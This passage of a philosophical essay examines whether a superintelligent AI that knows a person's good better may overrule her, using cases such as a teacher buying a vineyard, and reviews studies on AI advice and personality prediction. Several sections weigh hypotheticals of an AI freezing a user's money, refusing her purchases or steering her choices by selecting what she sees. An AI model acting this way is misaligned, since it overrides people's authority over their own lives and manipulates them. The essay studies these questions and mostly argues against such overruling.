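Richard Arneson argued against the strong version in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). He imagined Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she accepts a silly theory of art. Arneson held that the poem still makes her life better, rather than only adding something good to the world. He argued that if we compare two lives that differ only in the poem, most of us will judge the life with the poem better for the person living it.

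That answer is weaker than it looks, because we can easily admire a life for what it contains without thinking it went well for the person who lived it. Hurka's examples have the same weakness. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) mentions Kafka among the writers whose discontent with their work did not make it worthless. Kafka's manuscripts did have worth, but that doesn't settle how much good they did him.

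In Arneson's harder case, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but a Stoic philosophy has persuaded her that attachments make life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She is cheerful enough for other reasons. Few people will believe that the relationship adds nothing to her life. But unlike the misanthrope, Samantha loves the other person, and love is the sort of positive response Hawkins has in mind. The case is therefore good evidence against treating a person's opinion of her own life as decisive, but not against dependence.

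*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* offers a compromise in which a good benefits a person unless they rationally reject it. They still benefit if they endorse it without much wanting it, or feel indifferent to it. A rejection is rational if it would survive the removal of false information, distorted thinking and unexamined prejudice. The article's example is a government that favours the nuclear family because close relationships are good for people. A citizen who has thought carefully about family life and finds no meaning in that model would have grounds to object, even if everyone agrees that close relationships are good.

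It is hard to say which rejections are rational. The article's test is supposed to depend only on how a person reached her view, not on whether the view is correct. Yet the article counts the Stoic Samantha's rejection as irrational because it rests on a mistaken philosophy. If rejections based on mistaken philosophies don't count, the paternalist is back to judging people's values by his own, but if they do, a Stoic who has read widely and thought hard gets no benefit from being loved.

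#### When people come round

People sometimes endorse a thing only after someone has forced it on them. Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a child whose parents make him take piano lessons and who later agrees that they improved his life. Dworkin accepted that such lessons can benefit the child. This matters for a superintelligence because it could forecast who will later endorse what was forced on them. Arneson's most difficult case is Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom isn't ill, and he knows he would soon get over it, but he doesn't want that future now. If someone stops him, he will almost certainly be glad within the year. On the endorsement view, his later gladness would seem to make the rescue a benefit, though he fought it at the time.

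Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, argues that the view yields no sensible result when people change their minds. He cites Derek Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own work as they age. If a poet loved her poems at thirty and despises them at seventy, her latest opinion isn't obviously the one that counts. It is also unclear what a person has to endorse. Dax Cowart endorsed the life he had after his burns but never the forced treatment that saved it. His doctors benefited him if only the outcome needed his endorsement, but not if the use of force needed it too.

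Forced change can also produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify it. Arneson pointed out that a person who drifts between goals might be pressured into a way of life that she then affirms as best for her. Sládeček replies that she may value drifting while she is single and a steady career once she has a family, without concluding that the earlier years were worthless. That seems right, but it doesn't address the case of someone who came to despise her old life because of the pressure.

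Ronald Dworkin therefore required the change of mind to be genuine. As Clayton describes the condition, the person must have come to appreciate the merits of the alternatives through reflection. The article *Liberalism and Paternalism* calls Dworkin's limits on later endorsement arbitrary, and Wilkinson notes that the philosopher L. W. Sumner thinks even indoctrination can lead to authentic endorsement. The limits don't look arbitrary if the paternalist is a superintelligence that could have talked Mr. R. into either answer. If every way of winning a person over counted, endorsement would place no limit on what the superintelligence might do.

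Wilkinson also questions whether endorsement supports leaving people alone. Ronald Dworkin had appealed to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions. But he also held that doctors must give a transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness who asks for one against his own convictions. Integrity would favour refusing the request, so the rule against interfering with the man's choice must rest on something besides integrity.

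The weak version survives these objections. A forced benefit usually does a person less good than one she accepts, and sometimes much less. Even Arneson, who denies that anyone has to endorse a good to benefit from it, counts autonomy among the things that are good for people. He defines it as pursuing goals one has adopted after reflection, and concludes that a person will sometimes lose more in autonomy through interference than she gains in other ways. A superintelligence that cared about the teacher would have to count this loss. It would be largest in decisions about her work, her faith and the people she loves, and small in decisions about her brakes. But because a superintelligence could foresee the loss, it could also identify the cases where the benefit of force would outweigh it.

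### Deciding and predicting

If a person's endorsement and decisions make part of their good, some questions about that good have no answer yet for a forecaster to know. The philosopher Richard Moran did not argue for this directly, but his book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) shows why a forecast can't take the place of a decision.

Moran distinguished two ways of answering a question such as "Do I want to leave teaching?" The teacher could study evidence about herself, including her moods, her spending and her system's forecast, or she could think about classrooms and vines and make up her mind. Moran thought people usually know their own attitudes in the second way. For example, if someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you answer by looking at the sky.

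He described a patient whose psychoanalyst convinces her that she believes someone betrayed her. She accepts the evidence, but when she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she may answer no. She knows about her attitude the way she might know about a stranger's. A perfect forecast could leave the teacher in a similar position. If the system told her she was going to buy the vineyard, she would know what she was going to do without having any reason to do it.

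Moran was writing about self-knowledge. The teacher can make up her own mind and still be wrong about what is good for her, so anyone who claims that her decisions make part of her good must also show that some decisions can't be wrong in this way. The philosopher Ruth Chang has given an argument for this. In her 2014 talk *How to Make Hard Choices*, she describes leaving college unable to choose between philosophy and law. She listed the reasons on each side and wished she could know what her life in each career would be like.

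Chang thinks that would not have been enough. If the two careers had been exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would have made law the better choice. But in choices like this one, a small pay rise doesn't settle the choice. So neither career is better, and they aren't equal either. In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better, worse or equal.

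When options are on a par, existing reasons don't settle which to choose. Chang holds that a person can then commit herself to one of them, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Chang calls this "the power to create reasons for ourselves". If Chang is right, a person choosing between two careers that are on a par can make one of them better for her by committing herself to it.

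The pay-rise argument doesn't prove that parity exists, because someone who suspects that one career is far better, but doesn't know which, would also ignore a small rise. John Broome has argued that many such comparisons are vague, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. If so, the forecaster would still have no definite answer to find. But if all hard choices were hard because people know too little, a superintelligence could supply the missing knowledge, and a person's decisions would make no part of their good. There may be no general way to settle this at present. If a superintelligence knew everything about both lives and still could not rank them, that would be good evidence for Chang's view.

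Chang's own career fits more than one explanation. According to Farnam Street, she went to Harvard Law School, tried legal work briefly and then left for Oxford to study philosophy. A sceptic would say that philosophy had always been better for her and that she took time to notice. Chang says in the talk that she drifted into law out of fear of unemployment and never committed herself to it.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) seems at first to support the view that a person's decisions make part of her good. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a first child, where the experience is unlike any the person has had and may change what she cares about most. She can't imagine how parenthood would feel, so she can't choose on that basis. She could go by what other parents report, but Paul thinks that relying only on testimony and statistics would leave her own point of view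 out of one of the biggest decisions of her life. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

Most of this is about ignorance, and a superintelligence might know exactly what parenthood would be like for a particular woman. The change in her values is harder to deal with. If she now cares most about her research but as a mother would care most about her daughter, full information doesn't settle which values to go by. Sobel found the same tie between well-informed selves.

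In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that themselves transform a person. She argues that Paul's examples, where a later experience causes the change, pose no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. Only a choice that itself changes the chooser would fit the idea that decisions make part of a person's good. On Chang's view, a woman who commits herself to being a mother changes her reasons for action, even before a child arrives.

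### If an AI could predict the decision

A follower of Stephen or Conly could reply that the superintelligence may be able to predict the teacher's decision. Suppose it knows on Monday that she will commit herself to the vineyard on Friday. Even if her commitment is what makes the vineyard better for her, the system knows on Monday that it will be better. It seems to follow that nobody needs to wait for her to decide.

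Correctly predicting a decision does not have the same effect as making it. Suppose I know for certain that my neighbour will promise on Friday to feed my cat. She has no obligation to do so on Monday, and she never will if something stops her from promising. Similarly, the system can foresee the teacher's commitment, but the vineyard becomes better for her only because she commits to it. If the system correctly predicted her choice and bought her the vineyard on Wednesday, the purchase would not give her the reason that her commitment was going to provide.

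A paternalist also needs a mistake to correct, and when options are on a par, as when they are incomparable, choosing either one is not a mistake. Neither the vineyard nor the flat is worse before the teacher decides, and once she commits to the vineyard, it becomes the better option. This reply succeeds, but it protects less than it may seem to.

The teacher may be wrong to think the two options are on a par. Perhaps the soil is poor and she hates working alone, so the flat is clearly better for her. Whether the options are close enough for her decision to settle which is better depends on facts about them and about her, and a superintelligence could know those facts better than she does. She would then have authority only when options are on a par, and the system would be better placed to judge when they are.

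She may also be wrong about whether her commitment will last. If her system forecasts regret because she will stop caring about the vineyard, then the reason she created for herself will probably disappear while the debts remain. That would be an ordinary mistake about her own future, and the system would be right to point it out. If she would still be attached to the vines and the regret would only be a passing wish for an easier life, the forecast is a much weaker reason not to buy.

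The reply has more trouble with influence. An AI that can predict the teacher's decision can probably also steer it, by choosing which true things to show her first. If any commitment makes the chosen option better for her, an AI that steers her into committing to the flat has done her no harm. To resist this conclusion, someone who thinks decisions make part of a person's good has to add that the commitment must be her own work. This is close to Ronald Dworkin's demand for a genuine change of mind, and it is just as hard to say which influences it rules out. Moran offers some help. The AI can give her things to think about while she considers vines and classrooms, but if it selects them for their effect on her, it has already answered the question she believes she is deciding.

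### Two vocations and two drugs

Suppose Nadia, who is twenty-three, can train as a nurse or as a stonemason. A superintelligence has worked out both lives in detail and finds that they are on a par. She would do well in either, with different friends, satisfactions and injuries. Her neighbour Peter, who is sixty-eight, takes nitroglycerin for chest pain and has just bought sildenafil (Viagra) online. Both drugs widen the blood vessels, and Peter doesn't know that taking them together can lower his blood pressure enough to kill him.

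| | Nadia's two vocations | Peter's two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: how does the answer connect with what the person cares about? | She could come to love either kind of work | He wants to go on living |
| Endorsement: how much would force waste? | Possibly most of the benefit, unless she came to embrace the work | Very little, since he would be alive to do what he values |
| Making: does the person's decision settle what is better? | Yes | No |
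| What could a superintelligence correct? | False beliefs about pay, hours or the training | His belief that the drugs are safe together |

Peter should defer to the superintelligence about the drugs, as he should to any competent pharmacist. His decisions won't change what the drugs do to his blood pressure, and he will presumably be grateful for the warning. Nadia should also believe what it tells her about stonemasons' wages. But if she asks which life would be better for her, the correct answer is neither. If the system forced her into nursing, she would be no worse off than as a stonemason, apart from the lost endorsement, but it could not claim to have done it for her good.

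Both kinds of case can arise in medicine and in careers. If Peter learns about the danger, he may ask his doctor whether a different heart treatment would let him take sildenafil safely. Suppose one would, but it controls his chest pain less well. He then has to weigh pain against his sex life, and the two treatments might be on a par for him. Conversely, if Nadia faints at the sight of blood and always will, nursing may be worse for her, and her decision to be a nurse won't change that.

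Nobody has measured how many choices are on a par. Most daily decisions probably have better and worse answers given what the person already cares about, or else don't matter much. The likely exceptions are choices of work, partner, faith and home, and whether to have children, which are few but affect many later choices. Once Nadia has committed herself to nursing, a superintelligence could correctly tell her that a course in wound care would be good for her and a set of chisels would not, but only because she had first decided what she was trying to be.

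The teacher's choice might belong with either of her neighbours' cases, and the forecast of regret doesn't settle which. If a superintelligence established that the two options were on a par, it would have no grounds for freezing her money for her own good. If it established that the flat was clearly better, even allowing for how much she would resent being made to keep it, leaving the decision to her would need a justification other than the constitutive claim.

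## When knowing better justifies advising, and when overruling, 1986 to 2026

Suppose the flat is clearly better for the teacher, and her AI system knows it. Whether the system may then decide for her depends on how knowledge relates to authority. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, gave the most influential account of this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because, in his view, an authority earns its position by serving the people it directs.

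### Raz's test for authority

Raz was writing about practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that a binding directive gives a person a reason to do what it requires and a reason to set aside her own reasons for doing something else, even good ones. A sailor whose captain orders a turn to port shouldn't weigh the order against his own view of the wind.

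Raz's main test for when a directive binds is the normal justification thesis. As Himma quotes it in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, the thesis requires that a person be "likely better to comply with reasons" that already apply to him by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The authority must also base its directives on those reasons. A system that kept the teacher out of the vineyard to protect a lender would fail this requirement, however good its judgment.

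Peter has nitroglycerin and sildenafil in his bathroom cabinet. He wants to stay alive, and a pharmacist knows far better than he does which pills are safe to take together. Her instruction not to mix the two easily passes Raz's test. Instructions from a superintelligence would pass the test on a great many subjects.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz specified that an authority's directives bind only on matters where it is better to get the answer right than to decide for oneself. Kirby says this condition is mainly meant to protect autonomy. Raz thought autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", because they partly settle what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. An expert might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but she might still have no duty to marry the expert's choice.

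The condition probably protects the teacher, since she is deciding where to live and what work to do. But for Raz, stronger reasons can outweigh the value of deciding for oneself. If the vineyard were certain to ruin her, his theory might not leave the choice with her.

Raz also wrote in 2006 that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby asks whether this means people must believe an authority passes the test before it can bind them, and finds that Raz's views require both a yes and a no. Raz said that people who obey an authority keep their self-reliance because their own judgment led them to recognise it, which makes sense only if they do recognise it. But he also defended governments that act on true beliefs about the good life which some citizens reject, and those citizens may not think the government is a better judge than they are.

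If belief is necessary, a superintelligence has no authority over the teacher until she accepts, on good grounds, that it judges better than she does. By then she would normally keep the flat of her own accord, so nobody would have to freeze her money. If belief isn't necessary, a superintelligence could have authority over people who had never heard of it.

Raz's test also leaves out an option. It compares following directives with working out the reasons alone, but the teacher could listen to the system and then decide. Himma explains the test's appeal by comparing it with taking advice. But a good record gives the teacher the same reason to trust the system whether it advises her or commands her, so the comparison does little to show why it should command her.

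### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher, applied Raz's idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if I recognise that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, I should let their belief replace my own reasons rather than weigh it alongside them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange calls the main support for this the track-record argument, which is that anyone who mixes her own judgment with that of a more reliable source risks ending up less accurate than the source.

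Suppose a person picks the better of two options 70 per cent of the time and an AI does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over a thousand choices they will disagree about 320 times. The AI will be right in 285 of those cases and the person in 35. If she sometimes overrides the AI, she will make more mistakes than if she always followed it, unless she has some way of identifying the 35 cases, and feeling sure is unlikely to be enough.

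Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, hold that an expert's opinion is strong evidence that a person should weigh with the rest of her evidence. On the numbers above, she should make the same choice on either view, because 95 per cent reliability outweighs 70. The views can lead to different choices when she has unusually good evidence that the expert lacks. If the teacher heard this morning that her school is going to close, she shouldn't set that aside because of a forecast the system made last week.

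Lange applies both views to AI. The case for replacing one's own reasons looks strongest with a machine, which doesn't get tired and may have a better record than any human expert. But Lange thinks the usual objections are also stronger. Users may assume that a system with a superb record has already considered everything they know. A system that also selects what they read can reinforce their trust in it without their noticing. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons for her decision.

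Lange therefore prefers the evidence-weighing view, and says a user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the field in which people have tested it, it has shown bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the system probably hasn't considered. In ordinary cases this comes close to Zagzebski's advice, except that the user keeps watching for these warning signs.

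The teacher has one such sign. Her system's record gives her good reason to believe she will probably regret the purchase, but it doesn't support the further claim that she ought to keep the flat.

### Why knowing better may not confer a right to command

Even if the teacher ought to believe everything the system tells her, it doesn't follow that the system may stop her. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's knowledge is a good reason to take her advice, but in Estlund's view her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

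Estlund was mainly concerned with governments, which rule people who never agreed to be ruled. He argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, that wouldn't entitle him to rule atheists, who can reasonably doubt that he has it. Estlund makes the same objection to giving economists extra votes in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). Authority also doesn't disappear whenever whoever holds it is wrong. A jailer who privately thinks the jury made a mistake still may not release the prisoner.

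The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". That may be a fair criticism of majority rule, but it is less use against the teacher, who would answer that it is her life. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, on Bet On It, describes a different reply from Jason Brennan, a philosopher who favours giving more political power to the well-informed. Brennan claims that ignorant and irrational voters have no right to power over other people, not that experts have a right to rule. This can't justify freezing the teacher's money either, because she exercises no power over anyone else by buying a vineyard.

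Estlund's argument allows that reasonable people might all come to accept a superintelligence as an expert on regret or on drug interactions, if its forecasts had a long public record. They are much less likely to agree that it is an expert on how to live. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue similarly in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that AI estimates of what a whole population wants should guide people but not bind them, partly because a public has no single will for a machine to find.

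Daniel Groll, who distinguished a doctor's medical knowledge from knowledge of what matters to a patient, has also tried to say what kind of authority people have over their own lives. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), he describes two men who refuse feeding tubes they need. Bob understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits but doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor.

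Suppose Bob and Carl both go without the tube because they don't want it. Carl's surrogate has weighed his wishes along with everything else that affects him, and concluded that forcing the operation on him would do more harm than good. Bob's refusal works like an order that only he can give, so his doctor isn't supposed to consider what would be good for him when she decides. Groll calls Bob's will "structurally decisive" and Carl's "substantially decisive".

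So someone can do exactly what another person wants, because she wants it, and still fail to respect her. A superintelligence might release the teacher's money because it had calculated that her resentment would cancel the benefit of the flat. It would then be treating her like Carl, because her wishes prevailed only by happening to weigh enough, and it would have frozen the account if the calculation had come out slightly differently.

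Groll also explains why better knowledge doesn't weaken this authority. If I know something is false, I have no reason to believe it when you tell me it's true. But I can know that what you demand will do you no good and still have a reason to do it, because you are entitled to demand it. So a superintelligence might have no reason to believe what the teacher says about her future happiness, but still have to follow her instructions about her money.

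Groll leaves open why competent people have this authority. One possible answer is Mill's, that people fare better in a society that gives it to them. That answer depends on how well outsiders choose, and a superintelligence could change that.

In *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), Groll asks what right a paternalist violates. Suppose Fatima, who is losing her hearing, wants to go to a loud concert without earplugs, and her friend Rob hides her car keys. He has interfered with her property. If she instead needs to borrow Rob's car and he hides his own keys, many people would say he has done something similar to her, even though the keys are his. Groll's explanation is that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. Presents and surprise parties don't usually violate this right, because friends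 can normally assume they are welcome.

A company whose AI system refuses to carry out a customer's purchase might say that it has not interfered with her money and has only declined to help. On Groll's view, this defence fails if the company's overriding reason was the customer's own good and she had not authorised it to act on that reason.

In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, Parry (2026) develops the related idea that people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they have a right to control how others use their bodies and property. In the abstract of a 2024 talk with the same title, Parry says that when people reject a benefit, others "may not justify their actions by reference to those benefits". So once the teacher has refused the benefit of keeping the flat, the bank can't cite that benefit as a reason for anything it does to her, though it could still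 hold her payment because it suspected the seller of laundering money.

### When the benefits are large

If a person's refusal excludes the benefit from consideration altogether, the size of the benefit can't matter. Many philosophers find that too strong. They think paternalism always counts against an action but can be outweighed. *Paternalism and Exclusion* criticises Groll, Parry and others on these lines and proposes an account that doesn't exclude benefits. Birks (2018), in *How wrong is Paternalism?*, also argues against the common view that paternalism is wrong all things considered whenever it interferes with someone's autonomy.

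Arneson's Tom, who is competent but wants to kill himself over a rabbit, is a difficult case for Parry. Applied strictly, Parry's principle seems to forbid a neighbour from holding Tom back for Tom's own sake. The principle also has a sharp threshold, because competence comes in degrees but only competent people have the right. A surgeon could therefore operate for a modest benefit on a protesting patient who falls just short of competence, but not to save the life of one who just reaches it.

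Defenders of exclusion can point to Dax Cowart, who seems to have had a legitimate complaint even though he benefited about as much as anyone could. But it is more plausible that a competent refusal heavily discounts a benefit than that it cancels it. On that view, the neighbour may hold Tom back, because Tom loses an afternoon and keeps the rest of his life. Months of agonising treatment against Cowart's will are much harder to justify. It also matters how much more good overruling someone would do than advising them, because an AI that knows better can simply tell them so.

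### How much overruling adds to advice

Suppose a person faces two options, a right one worth 100 to her and a wrong one worth 40. Alone, she picks the right one 70 per cent of the time, so on average she gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. An AI picks the right one 95 per cent of the time, so if it always decided for her she would get 97 on average. If the AI only advises her, and she follows its advice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses as she would have alone, she gets an average of 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 82 = 94.

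Advice therefore gains her 12 of the 15 points that the AI's better judgment could bring, and overruling her would add only 3 more. Even that gain would disappear if having a decision imposed on her made her life about 3 per cent less good than if she had chosen the same thing freely.

The general formula needs five quantities:

- *G* is the value to her of the right option, and *B* is the value of the wrong one.
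- *p* is the chance that the AI picks the right option, and *q* is the chance that she picks it without help.
- *a* is the chance that she follows the AI's advice.

If the AI decides, she can expect *B* + *p*(*G* − *B*). If she decides alone, she can expect *B* + *q*(*G* − *B*). Advice gives her the first amount with probability *a* and the second with probability 1 − *a*. Subtracting the value of advice from the value of overruling leaves

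gain from overruling = (1 − *a*)(*p* − *q*)(*G* − *B*).

With the figures above, this is 0.2 × 0.25 × 60 = 3. Greater intelligence adds little, since even an AI that was never wrong would only raise *p* from 0.95 to 1, and the gain from 3 to 3.6. The gain shrinks toward zero if people nearly always follow good advice, as Peter presumably would about his pills. If two options are on a par, neither is the right one, so there is no *G* − *B* to gain.

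But the 3 per cent figure understates the case for overruling, because it averages the benefit over everybody. An AI could advise first and then overrule only the people who don't take the advice. Fewer people would be overruled, and each would gain more. The table again assumes that the AI's mistakes and the person's are unrelated.

| Whom the AI overrules | Share of people | Average gain for each | Loss from imposition that would cancel it |
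|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 3 | About 3% |
| Those who set the advice aside | 20% | 15 | About 15% |
| Those about to choose the option it advised against | 6.4% | 47 | About 50% |

The teacher is in the last row because she has heard the forecast and still means to sell. Advice usually works, but it has already failed with her. If the system's judgment of what was best for her really were 95 per cent accurate, forcing her to keep the flat would do her good unless being forced harmed her by about half its value.

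The table depends heavily on the assumption that the system is 95 per cent accurate, although its record covers only regret. It also depends on the assumption that the AI can learn nothing about the particular case from a person's disagreement. Mill thought people reject general advice mainly when it doesn't fit them. If the teacher tends to disagree in just the cases where the system has missed something, the system's accuracy in those cases will be well below 95 per cent, and overruling her could easily make things worse.

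### What happened when people took a chatbot's advice

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how often people follow personal advice from an AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talk for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had personal details about the user, how specific its advice was and how much its instructions stressed safety. Two to three weeks later they asked people what they had done.

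Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. The figure was 77.7 per cent when the model had personal details and 73.6 per cent when it did not. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. In the worked example, overruling everyone would gain about 3.7 points if *a* were 0.756 and 5.7 points if *a* were 0.62.

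These rates may overstate how often people would follow advice in a case like the teacher's. People reported their own behaviour, and much of the advice may have suited what they already wanted to do. Going to bed earlier is also a smaller decision than giving up a vineyard. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

The advice didn't make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the control group, and two to three weeks later there was no difference. Personal details helped a little, but only brought people level with the control group. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who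 are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

By the formula, advice should improve on deciding alone by *a*(*p* − *q*)(*G* − *B*), which is 12 points in the worked example. In the trial, *a* was high, but the advice had no detectable benefit. The most likely explanations are that GPT-4o's suggestions were little better than what people would have done anyway, or that the decisions made little difference within three weeks. In either case, forcing the remaining quarter to comply would probably not have measurably helped them. The result is not conclusive, because the control group also received some advice, and one conversation with a 2024 model is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

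Systems built for the purpose may help more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 486 students. Those who used the Flourish app had better moods, felt closer to their communities and were less lonely. The trial is evidence that an AI can support people, but it didn't test whether an AI could make their decisions for them.

### Where advice fails

Sometimes there is no time to advise. Mill's man at the bridge is the standard case, and a car that brakes before its driver has seen the child in the road is a modern one. In the formula, *a* is zero because nobody has given any advice. But these cases give paternalism little support, because both interventions serve a purpose the person already has, and there is time to talk once the emergency is over.

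The problem is harder when the AI knows something it can't explain. It might have found a pattern in millions of lives which shows that people like the teacher do badly on farms, but have no way to put that pattern into words she could follow. People seem to want reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So *a* could be low in exactly the cases where *p* is furthest above *q*.

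But people can use a forecast without understanding it. Most airline passengers couldn't follow the reasoning behind a storm warning, yet they accept a cancelled flight because forecasters have a track record. A superintelligence could show the teacher how often its unexplained predictions had come true for people in her position. If she still refused, she might be making a mistake, or she might have noticed that the record didn't cover what she was deciding.

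A track record helps less when the verdict is about values. If the system told the teacher that silence matters more than she thinks, and could give no reason that made sense to her, she would have no way to make that judgment her own. She can check whether it predicts regret correctly, but she has no past answers against which to check its claim about silence. Raz's demand that authority be knowable therefore counts against the system here.

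Advice also fails when people accept it but don't act on it. A smoker may agree with his doctor and keep smoking. Stephen made this objection to Mill in 1873, and making the AI more knowledgeable doesn't answer it, because the smoker doesn't lack knowledge. However, he can ask for help in advance, for example by telling an AI that manages his shopping to refuse to buy him cigarettes. The AI would then be following his own instruction when it refused, like the employer who was asked by the worker who drank away his wages to pay them into the bank.

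Suppose he tells the AI on Monday to ignore any later request for cigarettes, then asks for some on Friday. Both are orders from a competent adult about his own life. Groll explains why such orders are decisive, but not which one the AI should follow when they conflict. Always obeying Friday's order would make Monday's useless, but always obeying Monday's may enforce a resolution he has since reconsidered and rejected.

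A waiting period avoids most of this. The teacher could tell her system to hold any payment above a certain size for thirty days, then release it if she still wanted to make it. She would have chosen the delay herself, and her latest decision would still prevail when it ended.

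## How well machines know individual people, 2015 to 2026

The strongest case for overruling the teacher relied on a made-up example in which an AI picks the better option for a person 95 per cent of the time. Since 2015, researchers have tested how well real systems judge people's personalities, predict their answers to questions and guess their choices. The systems do some of this well, but few of the tests concern what is good for people.

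### Judging personality

A study of Facebook users made famous the idea that a computer might know you better than your friends do. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire measuring the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A computer model learned which Facebook Likes went with which scores. People who liked Salvador Dalí, for example, tended to score high on openness. Some volunteers invited a friend or relative to rate them on a 10-item form.

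The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that the model needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 to be as accurate as a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

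The comparison gave the model an advantage, because it had learned from thousands of questionnaires how people with particular Likes describe themselves. Friends filled in a short form and had no such training. Accuracy was also measured against the volunteers' own ratings, so if a man thought himself agreeable and his wife of thirty years did not, her rating counted as wrong.

Youyou and colleagues also checked the judgments against facts about people's lives, such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health. The model predicted these better than friends' ratings did, and predicted some of them better than the volunteers' own personality scores. Those scores came from a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that the model knew people better than they knew themselves. Volunteers already knew whether they took drugs, for example, without having to infer it from a personality score.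 A fairer comparison would have asked them directly, or asked them to predict whether they would still be taking drugs in five years.

Language models can now make similar judgments from ordinary speech. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, transcripts of people saying whatever came into their heads or keeping short video diaries. The models scored each speaker on the Big Five personality traits. Their scores agreed with the speakers' self-ratings at least as well as friends' and relatives' ratings typically do, and the average of all seven models agreed best. The scores also helped predict people's daily behaviour and mental health.

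The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* announced that AI might understand people "maybe even better than your close family and friends", but it says further down that the study did not test AI against friends or family. Wright and colleagues compared their results, from a little over 160 people, with figures from earlier research on other people, and the models matched those figures.

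Most of the same team then tried a harder task in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). They had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rate psychological problems in 108 people from one-minute diaries about the main event of each day. The average participant supplied about fifteen diaries of 120 words. The models' ratings of who had more problems overall had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's own reports. The correlation fell to 0.28 for whether a given person was having a worse day than usual, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the daily variation. An adviser would need both kinds of knowledge, since a teacher who is miserable in her job needs different advice from one who has had a bad week.

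*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from Facebook posts. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral to fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts would. The models' answers were not consistently closer to that person's when they were given the posts than when they were given nothing, and longer extracts did not reliably help. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes.

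These models are mostly older than the ones Wright and colleagues used, and people write posts for an audience. The results also depend on the measure. If a model rates everyone as fairly average but ranks them correctly, its scores will correlate well with people's own scores but be far off for unusual people, whom Mill expected a general rule to fit badly.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is an AI model that has data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, starting with their life story. GPT-4o then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

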